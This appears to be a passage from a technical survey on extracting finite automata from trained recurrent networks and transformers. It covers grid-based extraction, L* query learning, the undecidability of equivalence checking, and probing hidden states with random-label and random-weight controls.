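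They used second-order networks with two hidden units and 17 adjustable numbers, including the coordinates of the starting state. The training strings were Tomita's own, between 15 and 24 for each language. Blair and Pollack reported one network per language, and tested two of them again after further training:

| Tomita language | Passes through the training data | States, 200 × 200 | States, 500 × 500 | States in the minimal automaton |
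|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

All these networks had already learned their training strings. The networks for languages 4 and 6 became regular only with further training, and those for languages 2, 3 and 7 remained non-regular even after 10,000 passes.

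The network for language 5 is unusual because its machine shrank on the finer grid. Blair and Pollack took this as a sign that the network was regular but that the coarse grid had distorted it. The network's hidden states looked like scattered points with no obvious clusters, so an analyst who relied on clustering might have concluded that it had no automaton. The machine has seven states, but Tomita's language needs only four. Since splitting never separates equivalent states, the network had apparently learned a different regular language that fitted the same 20 training strings.

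The procedure can be informative even when it does not settle on an automaton. The early machines for language 2 were nondeterministic, but the outcome for a string is certain if its possible paths all end in accepting cells or all end in rejecting cells. After one round, the machine showed that the network rejects every string ending in 1. After two, it showed that the network accepts 10, 1010 and all further repetitions of 10, and rejects every string ending in 110.

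Blair and Pollack concluded that it may be easier for a small network to fit sparse data with a non-regular language than with the expected regular one. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, cite the result as evidence that networks sometimes learn non-regular languages even when a simple automaton would fit the data. Such a network might count symbols by moving its hidden state a little further with each one. One network per language is too few to show how common this is, and Blair and Pollack suggested that more comprehensive training sets might prevent it.

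### A sudden change during training

Blair and Pollack followed the network for language 4 closely enough to find when it became regular. After 371 passes it had learned the training strings, but the 500 by 500 grid gave machines with up to 2,564 states. One pass later, after the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004, the procedure stopped with Tomita's four-state automaton.

Pollack's *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (1991) had already described such jumps as "induction by phase transition". A small change in the weights can cause a bifurcation, a sudden change in where the hidden state ends up in the long run. The two-unit network has such a bifurcation. Its response unit stays low during a run of 1s only if the constant in its update for the symbol 1 is below about −20.134. At −20.13, the network rejects 000 followed by a run of 1s until the run reaches about 75 symbols,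 then accepts. At −20.14, it rejects the string however many 1s follow. The automaton therefore grows as the constant approaches the critical value and drops to four states once the constant falls below it.

The training error is a poor guide to this transition, because a tiny change in the weights can change the outputs on short strings, and therefore the error, only slightly. The effect of the transition appears on strings much longer than those in the training set.

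The example also shows how comparing two grids can fail. At −20.13, the response unit rises by less than 0.0002 per symbol at its slowest point. Rounding to either grid would cancel that movement, so both would give four states, although the real network eventually accepts strings that the four-state machine rejects. Finding more states on the finer grid is not conclusive either, since the network may be a finite-state machine with more states than the coarser grid can separate. Blair and Pollack described their results as strong empirical evidence, not a formal proof.

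### Whether longer training produces finite states

Manolios and Fanelli (1994) reported in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* that networks can become true finite automata if trained for long enough. They trained first-order networks on short strings and tested them on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, which the networks often classified without error. They attributed this to attractors that hold the hidden state in place, and found that a measure of clustering correlated with a network's stability on long strings. Blair and Pollack's three persistent exceptions show that long training is not always enough, at least with two hidden units and about 20 examples.

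Much larger training sets gave more regular results. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) trained simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units. For each language, they used 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, with a correct label after every symbol. The networks reached 100% accuracy on a separate set of strings within one or two passes through the training data, but the researchers continued training them for about 20 more.

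To extract an automaton, they built a prefix tree from each network's answers on a small new sample of strings, much as Alquezar and Sanfeliu had done with training strings. They then merged two states if the network gave the same answer for both and their hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.99. With 300 sample strings, this recovered the correct automaton in every run for languages 1 to 6 and in three out of five runs for language 7.

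Training beyond the point of perfect accuracy made extraction easier. For language 6, the network yielded the correct automaton from far fewer sample strings after 20 training passes than after two, although its accuracy had not changed. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued, with occasional sharp rises. Hidden states for the same automaton state had apparently moved closer together.

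Merrill and Tsilivis offered a tentative explanation. The weights kept growing during training, and large weights push tanh units towards −1 or 1. A fully saturated network, whose units take only those two values, is an automaton, like Zeng and colleagues' discrete networks. Two different hidden states then differ in at least one unit, so with 100 units the cosine between them is at most 0.98, and the threshold of 0.99 would never merge them. But their results do not establish that the trained networks had become finite-state machines in Blair and Pollack's sense, because they tested the extracted automata on strings of up to 50 symbols, and a slow drift might appear only on longer ones.

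### Why hidden states merge

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe studied how this merging happens. Their main task was streaming parity, in which the network reads 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. An automaton needs only two states for this. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to ten symbols, starting from small weights, and extracted an automaton after every pass. They assigned two strings to the same state if the distance between their hidden states was less than 1% of the standard deviation of all the hidden states.

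The extracted automaton began with few states, because small weights kept all the hidden states close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training string, so the network had in effect memorised the answers. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge until every transition led to an existing state. At that point the error on long strings fell abruptly at every length tested. The trained network remained accurate on strings of 10,000 symbols.

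A network's output varies continuously with its hidden state, so nearby hidden states have similar outputs. Suppose two strings need the same output, and the network already gives it for the first. Moving the second string's hidden state towards the first string's then moves its output towards the correct answer. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the error by bringing the two hidden states together, although nothing in the training objective rewards having few states.

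Van Rossem and Saxe modelled this for a single pair of nearby hidden states. They treated the positions of the two states, and the outputs after each continuation, as quantities that gradient descent can adjust freely. The squared distance between the states at the end of training is then

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

where B measures how much the correct outputs for the two strings differ over all the continuations in the training data. If the outputs ever differ, B is above zero and the states stay apart. If they always agree, B is zero, and the states merge exactly when A is negative. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of shared continuations and with how sharply the output changes between the two states. For a network with small initial weights, the condition for merging is roughly

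N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ > C

where N is the number of shared continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest one, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and C depends on the architecture. G, which is below 1, describes how strongly the untrained network shrinks distances at each step. This is the same contraction that produces misleading clusters before training, but here it helps the network form real automaton states.

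The condition predicts that merging needs enough data, small initial weights and sufficiently long strings, and the experimental results were consistent with this. Accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% when the training set was large enough and the initial weights small enough. Equivalent pairs of short strings often failed to merge, which left the automaton with many redundant states, but minimisation reduced it to the expected two. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar patterns with tanh units and on random automata with up to seven states.

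They also reported that all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output. For parity, this is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. Two strings with different parity need different outputs immediately, so a network that fits its training data cannot give them nearly identical hidden states. The dependence on string length and initial weights is a better test, because fitting the training data does not guarantee it.

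Van Rossem and Saxe showed that the average distance between hidden states never fell during training. This rules out the possibility that states only appeared to merge because all of them moved closer together while the threshold stayed fixed. Their model ignores noise, regularisation and interactions among more than two states, so there may be other routes to a finite-state machine than the one it identifies.

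### The cost of a fine grid

Blair and Pollack did not claim that their method was efficient for larger networks. Its grid grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, like the grid in the equal-interval search, but is much finer. With 500 points per unit, ten units give about 10²⁷ points. The program needs only the reachable points, but a non-regular network may reach very many. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the same exponential growth as a limit on extracting automata from networks that control an agent's actions.

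### The difficulty of an exact comparison

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a recurrent network and a probabilistic automaton assign the same probability to every string, even if the automaton is deterministic. The result applies to networks with rational weights, unlimited precision and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

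Their proof uses the fact that such a network can simulate any computer program. They built a network that reads only the letter a and gives "another a" and "end of string" a probability of 1/2 each while the simulated program runs, but changes these probabilities if the program halts. The network therefore matches a one-state automaton exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm that could always compare the two would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) had used a similar argument to show that comparing two recurrent networks is undecidable, whereas comparing two deterministic weighted automata takes polynomial time.

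The impossibility also holds for networks that accept or reject strings. For the same ReLU networks, no algorithm can always decide whether at least one string has a probability above a given threshold. If a network accepts exactly the strings above the threshold, this is the same as deciding whether it differs from an automaton that rejects every string.

Limiting the length of the strings makes the comparison decidable but not easy. Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that checking equivalence up to a given length is EXP-hard, so it takes exponential time in the worst case when the limit is written in binary. They also showed that deciding whether the two probabilities ever differ by more than a given amount, again up to a length limit, is NP-hard for any computable activation function, even if the network stores each number in two bits. But the network in that proof has no memory, and the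 difficulty comes from a nondeterministic automaton, so the proof does not show that comparing a low-precision network with a deterministic automaton is hard.

Keeping the network narrow does not avoid the problem either. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied ReLU networks that receive no input after the start and repeatedly apply the same function to their state. They asked whether any starting state in one region ever reaches another. An analyst faces the same kind of question when checking whether a long run of 1s can carry a rejecting state across the boundary. With layers only four units wide, the problem is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. It is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. However, each step in their construction passes through many layers, unlike a step of a simple recurrent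 network.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that limited precision makes any recurrent network on a real computer a finite automaton, so an exact comparison is possible in principle. But a network with 100 units of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰ states.

These hardness results all concern the worst case, and most rely on networks designed to be difficult. A trained network may be much easier to analyse, as the corrected two-unit network is. The undecidability is also one-sided when an algorithm can compute the network's and the automaton's answers exactly for any given string. Trying every string in order of length will then eventually find a disagreement if one exists, but if none does, the search never ends.

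## Extracting an automaton by querying the network

An analyst can also build an automaton from the network's outputs alone, by choosing strings, recording whether the network accepts them, and searching for strings on which the automaton and the network disagree. Weiss and colleagues did this in 2018 with the learning algorithm L*, using the hidden states only to search for disagreements. They extracted small, faithful automata from networks with hundreds of hidden units, often within seconds, and found mistakes in networks with perfect test scores. But the automaton's states describe the network's behaviour rather than its hidden states, and the search can stop too early and miss disagreements.

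### The L* algorithm

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) proved that an algorithm can learn any regular language exactly from two kinds of query. A membership query submits a string and returns whether it belongs to the language. An equivalence query submits an automaton and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, a string the automaton misclassifies. Membership queries alone can never identify the language, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers, as lecture notes from the University of Warsaw explain. Equivalence queries alone would be enough given unlimited time, but no algorithm can learn every regular language in polynomial time from only one kind of query, as *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) notes.

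L* keeps a table whose rows are prefixes and whose columns are suffixes. Each entry records whether the prefix followed by the suffix belongs to the language. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix gives different answers after them. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state until a new column separates them. Before L* proposes an automaton, the table must meet two conditions:

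- Adding one symbol to a prefix must give a row that some listed prefix already has. If it doesn't, the extended string becomes a new prefix.
- Two prefixes with the same row must still have matching rows after any one symbol. If they don't, L* adds a column that separates them.

For the language without 000, the table starts with only the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The empty string, 0 and 1 all belong to the language, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. Suppose the equivalence query returns the counterexample 000. L* adds 0, 00 and 000 as prefixes. The rows for 0 and 00 are still identical, but another 0 keeps the first string in the language and takes the second out of it, so L* adds a column for the suffix 0. The empty prefix and 0 then have the same row, but adding a 0 to each gives 0 and 00, whose rows now differ. This requires a column for 00:

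| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | Followed by 00 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | yes | yes | q1 |
| 0 | yes | yes | no | q2 |
| 00 | yes | no | no | q3 |
| 000 | no | no | no | q4 |
| 1, 01 and 001 | yes | yes | yes | q1 |
| 0000 and 0001 | no | no | no | q4 |

The last two lines give the remaining transitions. For example, 001 has the same row as the empty string, so a 1 leads from q3 back to q1. The second equivalence query confirms the automaton after membership queries on only 19 different strings.

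Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) bound the number of queries for a version of L* that handles counterexamples slightly differently. If the minimal automaton has m states, the alphabet has L symbols and the longest counterexample has length n, the algorithm needs at most m equivalence queries and m²(1 + L) + m log n membership queries.

### A trained network as the source of answers

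The analyst can answer a membership query just by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because no algorithm can always decide whether a network and an automaton accept the same strings.

One substitute is random testing, which Angluin proposed herself, according to *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the number of random samples for the i-th equivalence query as

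n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

If the analyst accepts an automaton only when it agrees with the network on all n samples, the chance of accepting one that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of strings is at most δ. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the first query needs 74 samples. The guarantee covers only strings drawn in the same way as the samples, so it gives little assurance about rare kinds of string.

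Weiss and colleagues instead compared the L* automaton with a second machine, built from a partition of the hidden states. The partition begins as a single cell. The program explores the network much as the equal-interval search does, but also tracks which state the L* automaton reaches on each string. Two things can go wrong:

- The network and the L* automaton classify a string differently. That string is a counterexample.
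- Two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the L* automaton. The automaton is minimal, so some suffix separates the two states. The program runs the network on both strings with this suffix added. If the network contradicts the automaton on either, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell is too coarse, and the program splits it.

On the two-unit network for strings without 000, the empty string and 0 both start in the single cell, but they lead to different states of the automaton, q1 and q2. Appending the suffix 00 to each string separates these states, because the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, as the automaton does. The program therefore splits the cell.

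The first split deliberately creates many cells, up to 1,024, by cutting the state space along the ten units where the conflicting hidden states differ most. Each later split adds one cell, using a support vector machine to draw a curved boundary. This classifier separates two groups by the widest possible margin. The analyst also supplies one accepted and one rejected string, because the comparison might otherwise stop at a one-state automaton.

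The automaton and the network can still disagree on some strings after the comparison finishes. The two-unit network wrongly accepts 000 followed by thirteen 1s. The exploration does not continue from a cell it has already expanded, so it would probably stop after the second of those 1s and accept the four-state automaton. An exact equivalence query would return that string, and L* would then find the network's true 16-state machine.

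### Results on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two common kinds of gated network, GRUs and LSTMs. For each Tomita language, it extracted the correct automaton from one GRU in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on random languages with five or ten states. For 36 of these networks, the comparison finished and the extracted automaton was correct.

The table shows GRUs trained on ten-state languages over three letters, with three networks in each row. The query method had 30 seconds per network, and the equal-interval search had 50 seconds at q = 2:

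| Hidden units per layer | States, query method | Fidelity at length 1,000 | States, equal intervals | Strings of length 15 that the equal-interval machine could process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.93% | about 4,600 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 99.93% | about 3,200 | 0% |
| 500 | 10, 10, 10 | 99.90% | about 1,200 | 0% |

The equal-interval machines were incomplete, and larger networks gave smaller machines only because each network update took longer, so fewer updates fit within the time limit. L* has a complete automaton early in its run and can return it if stopped, so the time limit does less harm.

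In a later experiment with 180 networks, k-means clustering did as well as the query method on GRUs trained on the smaller languages, though much worse on LSTMs. Random testing was also enough to extract all seven Tomita languages. The query method depended on its aggressive first split and extra test strings. When the researchers removed them, most of the first automata L* produced passed the comparison immediately, and fidelity fell.

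The partition-based search of the hidden states helped most where random strings are uninformative. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. A random string over these 28 symbols rarely contains nested, balanced parentheses. In 400 seconds, random testing produced automata that handled nesting to a depth of two for the GRU and three for the LSTM. The partition-based search reached a depth of eight for both, and its automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. No finite automaton can handle every depth, so each new counterexample typically led L* to add one more level of nesting.

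The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. Other networks with perfect scores had more obvious faults:

| Task | Strings classified without error | A string the network wrongly accepted | States in the last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 training, 2,000 test | 25.net | 134 |
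| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 20,000 training, 2,000 test | aca11 | 118 |

For the second task, L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. The comparison took another 85 seconds to find that the network accepts aca11, which lacks the digits 2 to 5. An analyst who had stopped at the correct automaton would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned the rule. On the email network, random testing found no counterexample in 400 seconds other than the one supplied at the start.

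### What the states describe

For any two states in an L* automaton, there is a suffix after which the network gives different answers, so any automaton that matches the network exactly must have at least as many states. A large L* automaton is evidence that the network's behaviour is complicated, whereas an equal-interval machine may be large only because the grid is fine.

The guarantee is a drawback when a network makes scattered mistakes, because L* treats every answer as exact and keeps adding states to reproduce the errors. The 134-state automaton for the email network did little better than chance on the training strings. For imperfect networks, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds improved fidelity only slightly, and most of the extra time went to filling in L*'s table.

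Large alphabets increase the number of queries, because L* must try every symbol from every state. By the Oxford bound, an automaton with 134 states and an alphabet of 38 characters can require about 700,000 membership queries. A ten-state automaton over a vocabulary of 50,000 words could require five million.

Unlike clusters of hidden states, the states that L* finds need not correspond to anything inside the network. Each is a group of strings after which the network behaves alike on the suffixes tested, so the same procedure would work on a lookup table. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider it a strength of Weiss and colleagues' method that its partition links the automaton's states to regions of the state space. But the program draws those boundaries to fit the automaton, so the match is weak evidence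 that the network organises its hidden states this way. An analyst would need to test the regions on new strings.

### Networks that output probabilities

A network that predicts the next symbol gives a probability for each possible symbol instead of accepting or rejecting. It corresponds to a weighted automaton. In the deterministic form, each state has one next state for each symbol and its own probabilities for the next symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted L* to these deterministic automata in 2019.

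The table entries are now probabilities, which a trained network almost never repeats exactly, so the algorithm has to treat similar rows as equal. However, two rows that are each similar to a third may not be similar to each other. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, a probability of 0.54 matches both 0.50 and 0.58, which differ by 0.08. The extracted states can therefore depend on how the algorithm groups the rows.

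*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) avoids this problem by requiring a congruence, a grouping in which strings from the same group still share a group after the same symbols are added to each. Its algorithm finds the automaton whenever the number of groups is finite. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) extends this approach to language models restricted by a rule that gives some symbols zero probability, and applies it to text generated by GPT-2. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a formal reduction from text-generating transformers to weighted automata, but concludes that any method of capturing the transformers' probabilities over a realistic vocabulary faces a computational barrier.

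### Querying transformers

Membership queries work on transformers as they do on recurrent networks. The partition-based equivalence query is harder to transfer because a transformer processes the whole string at once and carries no hidden state from one symbol to the next.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. Where the transformer had learned a language perfectly, the automaton always agreed with it. The parity result is harder to interpret, because the automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings but the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%. If these scores come from the same strings, the automaton disagreed with the recurrent network it was extracted from on about half of them. Possibly the transformer, which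 scored only 50% on parity, gave nearly every string the same answer, which a very simple automaton can match.

Adriaensen and Maene removed the intermediate network and ran Weiss and colleagues' method directly on small one-layer transformers, using the activations just before the output layer as the hidden state. For five of their seven languages, they recovered the target automaton in all three runs. For parity, they recovered it in two of three runs, although these transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Near the end of strings of length 100, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time. The comparison evidently stopped before reaching strings long enough to show the failure.

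The method was more revealing for transformers trained only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of strings made only of 1s, the transformer classified none of the tested positions correctly, but the extracted machine matched the transformer perfectly. The machine lacked the rejecting state that a string enters at its first 0 and never leaves. The transformer had not learned this state because no training string entered it.

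Da Silva and Yovine queried a transformer trained on balanced brackets and extracted a grammar that can describe nesting of any depth. In one version, taken from earlier work on recurrent networks, the learning algorithm treated every unbalanced string as rejected without querying the transformer. It returned a perfect two-rule bracket grammar after 136 queries. When they separately gave the transformer the 78 unbalanced strings from those queries, it accepted 33. A second version used the transformer's real answers, and the transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of the 12,001 queries about unbalanced strings. The first version returned the correct grammar because the rejection of unbalanced strings was built into the algorithm.

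## Reading hidden states with probes and controls

To use a probe, the analyst names a property, such as the automaton state that a string reaches, and trains a small classifier to predict it from the hidden state. Cluster analysis and automaton extraction group the hidden states first, and the analyst then works out what the groups mean. Probes work on networks far too large to plot or divide into cells. But a probe can score well because of structure the network had before training, or because the probe itself learned the task. Researchers therefore compare probes with controls that use random labels or random weights, and change hidden states directly to check whether the network uses the property.

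### How to train a probe

The usual probe is linear. Given a hidden state h, it computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where A and b are the probe's own trained weights. Each row of A gives a score to one possible value of the property, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe predicts the value with the highest score.

For the two-unit network that recognises strings without 000, the following scores, set by hand, are enough to identify the state of the four-state automaton:

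| Automaton state | Score |
|---|---|
| q1 | 2h₂ − 1 |
| q2 | h₂ − 0.25 |
| q3 | 0 |
| q4 | 5 − 10h₁ |

After the string 0, the hidden state is (1.00, 0.50) and the probe's scores are 0, 0.25, 0 and −5, so it correctly predicts q2. The probe also labels all three rejecting cells from the equal-interval search as q4, so no minimisation is necessary. The network wrongly accepts 000 followed by thirteen 1s, and the probe reflects this error by predicting q1 instead of q4.

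A sound experiment has six steps:

1. Write down the value of the property after every symbol, before looking at any hidden states.
2. Freeze the network, run it on a sample of strings, and record each hidden state with its label.
3. Divide the data by whole strings, and include test strings that differ from the training strings in length or vocabulary.
4. Train a linear probe on many more examples than there are hidden units, so that it cannot separate random groups as Bullinaria's discriminant analysis did.
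5. Compare the score with those of a constant guess, the same probe trained on random labels, and the same probe trained on an untrained network.
6. Change the hidden state along the direction the probe has found, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Testing a hypothesis about a recurrent network

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) is the closest successor to the analyses of the 1990s. Hupkes and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks (GRUs) with 15 hidden units to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time and giving the answer at the end. They used probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to find out which procedure the networks had learned.

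Hupkes and colleagues considered two procedures. The recursive one works out each bracket separately and stores unfinished subtotals on a stack. The cumulative one keeps a single running total and records whether to add or subtract the next number. After the 3 in the example, the recursive procedure holds −1, the value of the inner bracket, while the cumulative procedure holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

They first plotted the activations of individual units. Some seemed to follow the switch between adding and subtracting, but the plots did not show which procedure the network used. They then trained linear probes to predict the values that each procedure would hold after every symbol. On sums of nine numbers, longer than any in training, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another probe predicted whether the network should be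 adding or subtracting with 93% accuracy.

The cumulative procedure fit imperfectly. Its probes did badly on sums with right-nested brackets. The predicted total also changed slightly with every symbol, whereas the real running total changes only when a number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues suggested that the network combines information more gradually than their procedure does. Their method could only rank the two procedures they had thought of, whereas cluster analysis can reveal a grouping nobody proposed in advance.

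### Comparing hidden states with a known automaton

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether a simple function could map a network's hidden states to the states of the minimal automaton. They generated about 500 regular languages, with minimal automata of up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a recurrent network on 1,000 strings, half of which belonged to the language. They made the other half by swapping or shuffling the symbols of accepted strings.

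They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the automaton state. The nonlinear probes were no more accurate, so there was little sign that the linear probes had missed any information. But accuracy was generally not very high, and it was lower for larger automata.

Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks treated some automaton states as the same. They repeatedly merged the two states whose merger raised the probe's accuracy most, until only two groups were left. Merging always makes the task easier, because the probe has fewer states to choose from, so they compared the results with random merges. The chosen merges raised accuracy faster than the random ones, and a few were usually enough.

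They also tested whether the merged states preserved the automaton's transitions. Write f(h) for the automaton state that the probe predicts from hidden state h, δ for the automaton's transition function and α for the function that assigns each state to its merged group. When the network reads symbol a and moves from h to h′, the transition is preserved if

α(f(h′)) = α(δ(f(h), a))

After a few merges, it was also true for a high share of steps that reading the state and then following the automaton led to the same group as letting the network take the step and then reading the state.

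Some merges had a clear interpretation. For a language of simple email addresses, the first merge joined two states that both read a run of letters, but at different places in the address. For a language of dates, merges tended to join states reached at the same position in the string.

No two states of a minimal automaton are equivalent, so a network that gave two of them the same hidden states would misclassify some longer string. Either the networks made such mistakes, or the probes failed to detect a difference between the states. Michalenko and colleagues thought that the networks had merged the states, because even an oversized nonlinear probe never fitted its training data perfectly. The networks may not have needed to keep every state apart to fit a training set of only 1,000 strings.

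Networks trained on more data gave a better match. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind cluster-based extraction, that hidden states with the same meaning form clusters. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs of several sizes on 59 regular languages, including three of Tomita's, with 50,000 training strings for each language. They analysed the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy.

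They ran each network and the correct automaton on the same 2,000 strings, which gave about 10,000 hidden states labelled with automaton states. To measure how well a cluster matched the automaton, they used its ambiguity,

amb = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to automaton state i. The base of the logarithm is the number of states in the automaton, so ambiguity ranges from 0, when the whole cluster belongs to one state, to 1, when it is spread evenly over all of them. With four automaton states, a cluster divided equally between two of them has an ambiguity of 0.5.

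A linear probe trained by logistic regression separated the automaton states perfectly in 91% of the networks. Clustering, which doesn't use the labels, was less reliable. With eight times as many clusters as automaton states, k-means matched the automaton states perfectly in 58% of the networks. Its average ambiguity was only 0.018, but the worst case reached 0.67. Mean shift, another clustering method, scored better than the probe at some settings, but only by creating up to 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 hidden states, and a perfect match means very little with so many clusters.

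These results support the clustering assumption for most well-trained networks, if the analyst allows plenty of clusters and merges the surplus later. Muškardin and colleagues also found that ambiguity fell as accuracy rose during training, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96 for the networks they plotted. Contraction alone doesn't explain this improvement, because it already produces clusters before training. But the strings had at most 15 symbols, and drift might mix separate states on longer strings. Muškardin and colleagues warned against relying on clusters alone in safety-critical applications.

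### Controls with random labels

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as the network. If every input produces a different hidden state, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling of the inputs, however meaningless. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this ability directly. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read text in both directions, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags.

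For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. The random tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was only slightly better at the real task but much better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a popular way of restricting probes by randomly switching off units during training,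 did not reliably help.

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained recurrent network that read ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Source of hidden states | Accuracy of linear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Accuracy alone can understate what a network has learned about parts of speech. A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on a network with random recurrent weights, but Hewitt and Liang argued that the two probes succeed for different reasons. Word identity is easy to recover from the untrained network, and most words usually have the same part of speech. Word identity is harder to recover from ELMo's second layer, so the probe there must rely more on something the network has learned.

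*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states really encode the property. This may be true, but high selectivity does not show that training produced the property. The recurrent network with random weights also had a selectivity of 20.6, probably because its trained word vectors already carried information about parts of speech. An analyst therefore needs both random labels, to test the probe, and random weights, to test what training added to the network.

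*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. Its method prompts a language model instead of attaching a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that the method itself learned little. If the hidden states identify each word, they already contain most of what the control task requires. A high control score can therefore reflect information in the network as well as the probe's capacity.

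A good control should test the simplest alternative explanation. For the Reber grammar, the hidden state might record only the last two letters, which always identify the node. The analyst could give each of the 18 possible two-letter endings a random node label and train a second probe on these labels. If the second probe did as well as the first, the original result would show only that the hidden states kept recent letters.

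*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it reach the right answer. Earlier states helped more often than later ones, so the probes might have succeeded by detecting only a state's position. To test this, one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes were scored on the probability of ranking a successful state above an unsuccessful one, for which chance is 0.5. The real probes beat the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone could not explain their success.

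### Features of random transformers

Kolen's comparison with an untrained network has returned in research on sparse autoencoders. These networks approximate an activation vector x as

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where the dⱼ are a large set of learned directions, called features, and nearly all the coefficients zⱼ are zero for any one input. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. The analyst interprets the features afterwards, as with clusters.

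In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature from text that activated it, and used the explanation to predict which other words would activate it. The prediction scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. When each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The random transformers had evidently preserved regularities in the text that people could describe, even without training.

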